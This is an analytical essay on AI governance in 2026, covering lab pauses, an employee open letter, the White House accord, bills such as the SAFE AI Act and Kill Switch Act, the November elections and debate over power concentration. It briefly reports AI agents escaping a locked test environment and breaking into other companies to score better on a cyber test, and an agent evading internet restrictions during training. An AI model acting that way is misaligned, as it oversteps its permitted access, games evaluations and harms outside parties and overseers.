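In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, apparently to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said that the incident had made OpenAI pause model training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

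A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

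The employees who signed asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One such tool might be a way for inspectors to check how a datacentre is using its chips. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an earlier letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The employees' request was much milder, but the tools would restrict their own work.

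Developers then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Meta postponed its Muse model for months. The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of concern than a signature is. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

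In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

- Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
- The industry would coordinate the pace of progress.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Giella reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither company could take the other two steps alone.

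Trump was not persuaded, and within days he declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to a September Axios report. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members of Congress had not agreed on a plan either. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone.

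Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar nevertheless introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several employees of AI companies supported it. The ban would be hard to apply. The sponsors' official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet that definition.

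Near the end of the month, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions to question an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported the pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of its next model.

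On 25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that his government would propose a warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system could stop either country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But it would not limit what either country builds, so it would do little to ease the fear of falling behind.

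On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump encouraged them to police themselves. Trump had accepted some of what Amodei wanted, but no court could enforce the accord.

### The election and Wang's warning

In the November elections Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and datacentres had strongly influenced their vote. The Associated Press reported that in a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

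On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from Claude, though nobody had yet verified the proof. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that models still lacked mostly specialist know-how and experiments rather than intelligence. He doubted that people could stay in control of AI that improved itself without limits, and called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

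Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress could not wait until 2027, and she and Sanders both called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In comments that Common Dreams published, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted developers to immediately stop training new frontier models and the United States to negotiate with China.

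Wang replied to another critic that Meta had delayed Muse and signed the accord. Wang also said that Zuckerberg wanted every developer to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving customers instead of using AI to improve AI. Zuckerberg's position is close to Bostrom's idea of speeding up some uses of a technology and holding back others. But outsiders can't easily check how a company divides its computing power.

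OpenAI moved in the same direction a week later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. These two aims conflict, because competition puts any company that respects a limit at a disadvantage.

### What became binding

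By early December no federal law limited how fast American companies could develop AI. The table shows the status of the main measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' pauses | Each company sets its own terms | Nobody outside the company |
| White House accord | Signed but voluntary | Nobody, through the courts |
| US–China dialogue | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | Neither country can make the other slow down |
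| California's SB 53 | In force | The state's attorney general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | The Homeland Security Department, if it passes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | A new federal department, if it passes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Department, if it passes |

On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but an auditor whom the company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient.

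California's SB 53 is binding and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws can make developers more careful, but they were not written to set the pace of AI research.

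The bills in Congress would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The fine is less than a fifth of OpenAI's recent daily revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the July breach that made it urgent, because that breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

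Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Officials could also limit how quickly capabilities grow and require human supervision of AI research. The bill is the first to address the pace of AI development directly, and it has a Republican sponsor. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous system almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

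A competing bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. If they are right, officials already have more influence over releases than any statute gives them. A president could use such informal influence to protect the public or to favour friendly companies, and a company would struggle to challenge it in court.

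### When those able to govern decline

Governance could not come first at the federal level in September 2026, because the president refused to impose rules, Congress could not agree, and the companies could bind only themselves. Morozov objects that Benanav's plan for democratic investment doesn't explain how anyone would win the new institutions. The same objection applies to calls for rules before further progress.

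The events do not fit neatly with the power-first view either, since on that view a technology's owners should resist public control. In 2026 Amodei and Altman asked for more government involvement, and an elected president turned them down. Their requests may have been partly tactical, because asking for rules carries little risk when the president is unlikely to agree. But letting outside evaluators into their companies has real drawbacks for them, and both had promised to do it before Trump offered his accord.

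Less than two months after Trump rejected guardrails, voters gave control of Congress to a party that had promised to regulate AI. This shift in power happened through existing institutions, without any change in who owned the companies. Still, the new majority cannot do much on its own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can also veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

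Congress could avoid a direct fight with the president by adding AI rules to a bill he needs. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. These restrictions would slow China's developers rather than American ones, which explains why they were easier to agree on.

The SAFE AI Act may also take effect too late. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of it would not take effect until September 2028, though the emergency power to halt a system would cover part of the gap. This timetable supports Amodei's warning in June that AI moves far faster than political institutions.

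Governance did not come first in 2026, but developers did interrupt technical progress by stopping some training after their systems did things that frightened them. This kind of governance depends on a visible accident that does little lasting damage, such as the July breach. There might be no such warning if an AI system hid its behaviour, or if an executive quietly used one to gain power.

### Whether safety rules hand control to a few firms

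In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that restricting access to AI for safety lets a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research and which ideas they may pursue. He agrees that AI could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but worries that people who take AI's dangers seriously will make its owners too powerful.

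Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly make Claude's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers complained. He thinks the withdrawal does not settle the matter, because the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. Willison notes a similar tension in Anthropic's public position. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, where a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A crackdown might prevent misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

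Konwinski also thinks that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, whereas the universities that produced much of the early AI research can no longer use the best systems. He compares AI with the internet, which stayed open because engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so anyone could build on it. He proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, charities and companies, with enough computing power to work on frontier models.

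The comparison with the internet is weaker than it looks, because nobody could use a web page format to design a virus, and engineers could correct a faulty format in the next version. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The earlier calculation would therefore treat the damage from such a model as damage a country cannot repair, so the case for waiting is stronger before an open release than before one the developer can withdraw.

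Aviation is also a mixed example, because investigators share what they learn from crashes, but governments license pilots, certify aircraft and ground those that seem unsafe. The industry became safer through both openness and compulsory rules. Konwinski opposes unconditional openness, so he could accept rules of this kind if a public body wrote them and outside researchers could check the evidence.

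The larger problem for his argument is that AI was already concentrated before Washington had any binding safety rules. A few companies controlled most of the chips and computing power. *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, January 2026) cited research in which closed models took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Customers stay partly because their software depends on one company's model and would be expensive to rewrite. Safety rules cannot have caused this concentration, and removing them would not undo it. Brookings recommends making it easier to move data and switch suppliers, which would weaken the incumbents without making any dangerous model public.

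Badly designed rules could still make the concentration worse. Frey's warning that incumbents lobby for licences applies to the MONITOR Act, since a start-up would find it harder than Google to survive the wait for approval. The Kill Switch Act avoids much of this problem because it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A research commons that gave its models away would therefore be exempt. This exemption protects small developers, but it would also apply to a dangerous model that nobody had made money from.

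Fithian replies that a compulsory pause would take power away from the industry's leaders, because they would no longer decide how fast to develop AI. This depends on who has to stop. If a pause applied only to the most advanced models, smaller developers could catch up, and the market would become less concentrated. If it applied to everyone, the leading companies would keep their lead and their customers until it ended. The officials who decided when to end it would also have considerable power over which company won.

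Konwinski's commons would give the public an alternative to both the companies and those officials, but he concedes that it could not match the largest developers' budgets. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Researchers with less money might still find safer designs or, if given access, independently test other developers' models. Unless governments built their own datacentres, the commons would probably have to rent computing power from the same few companies it was meant to balance.
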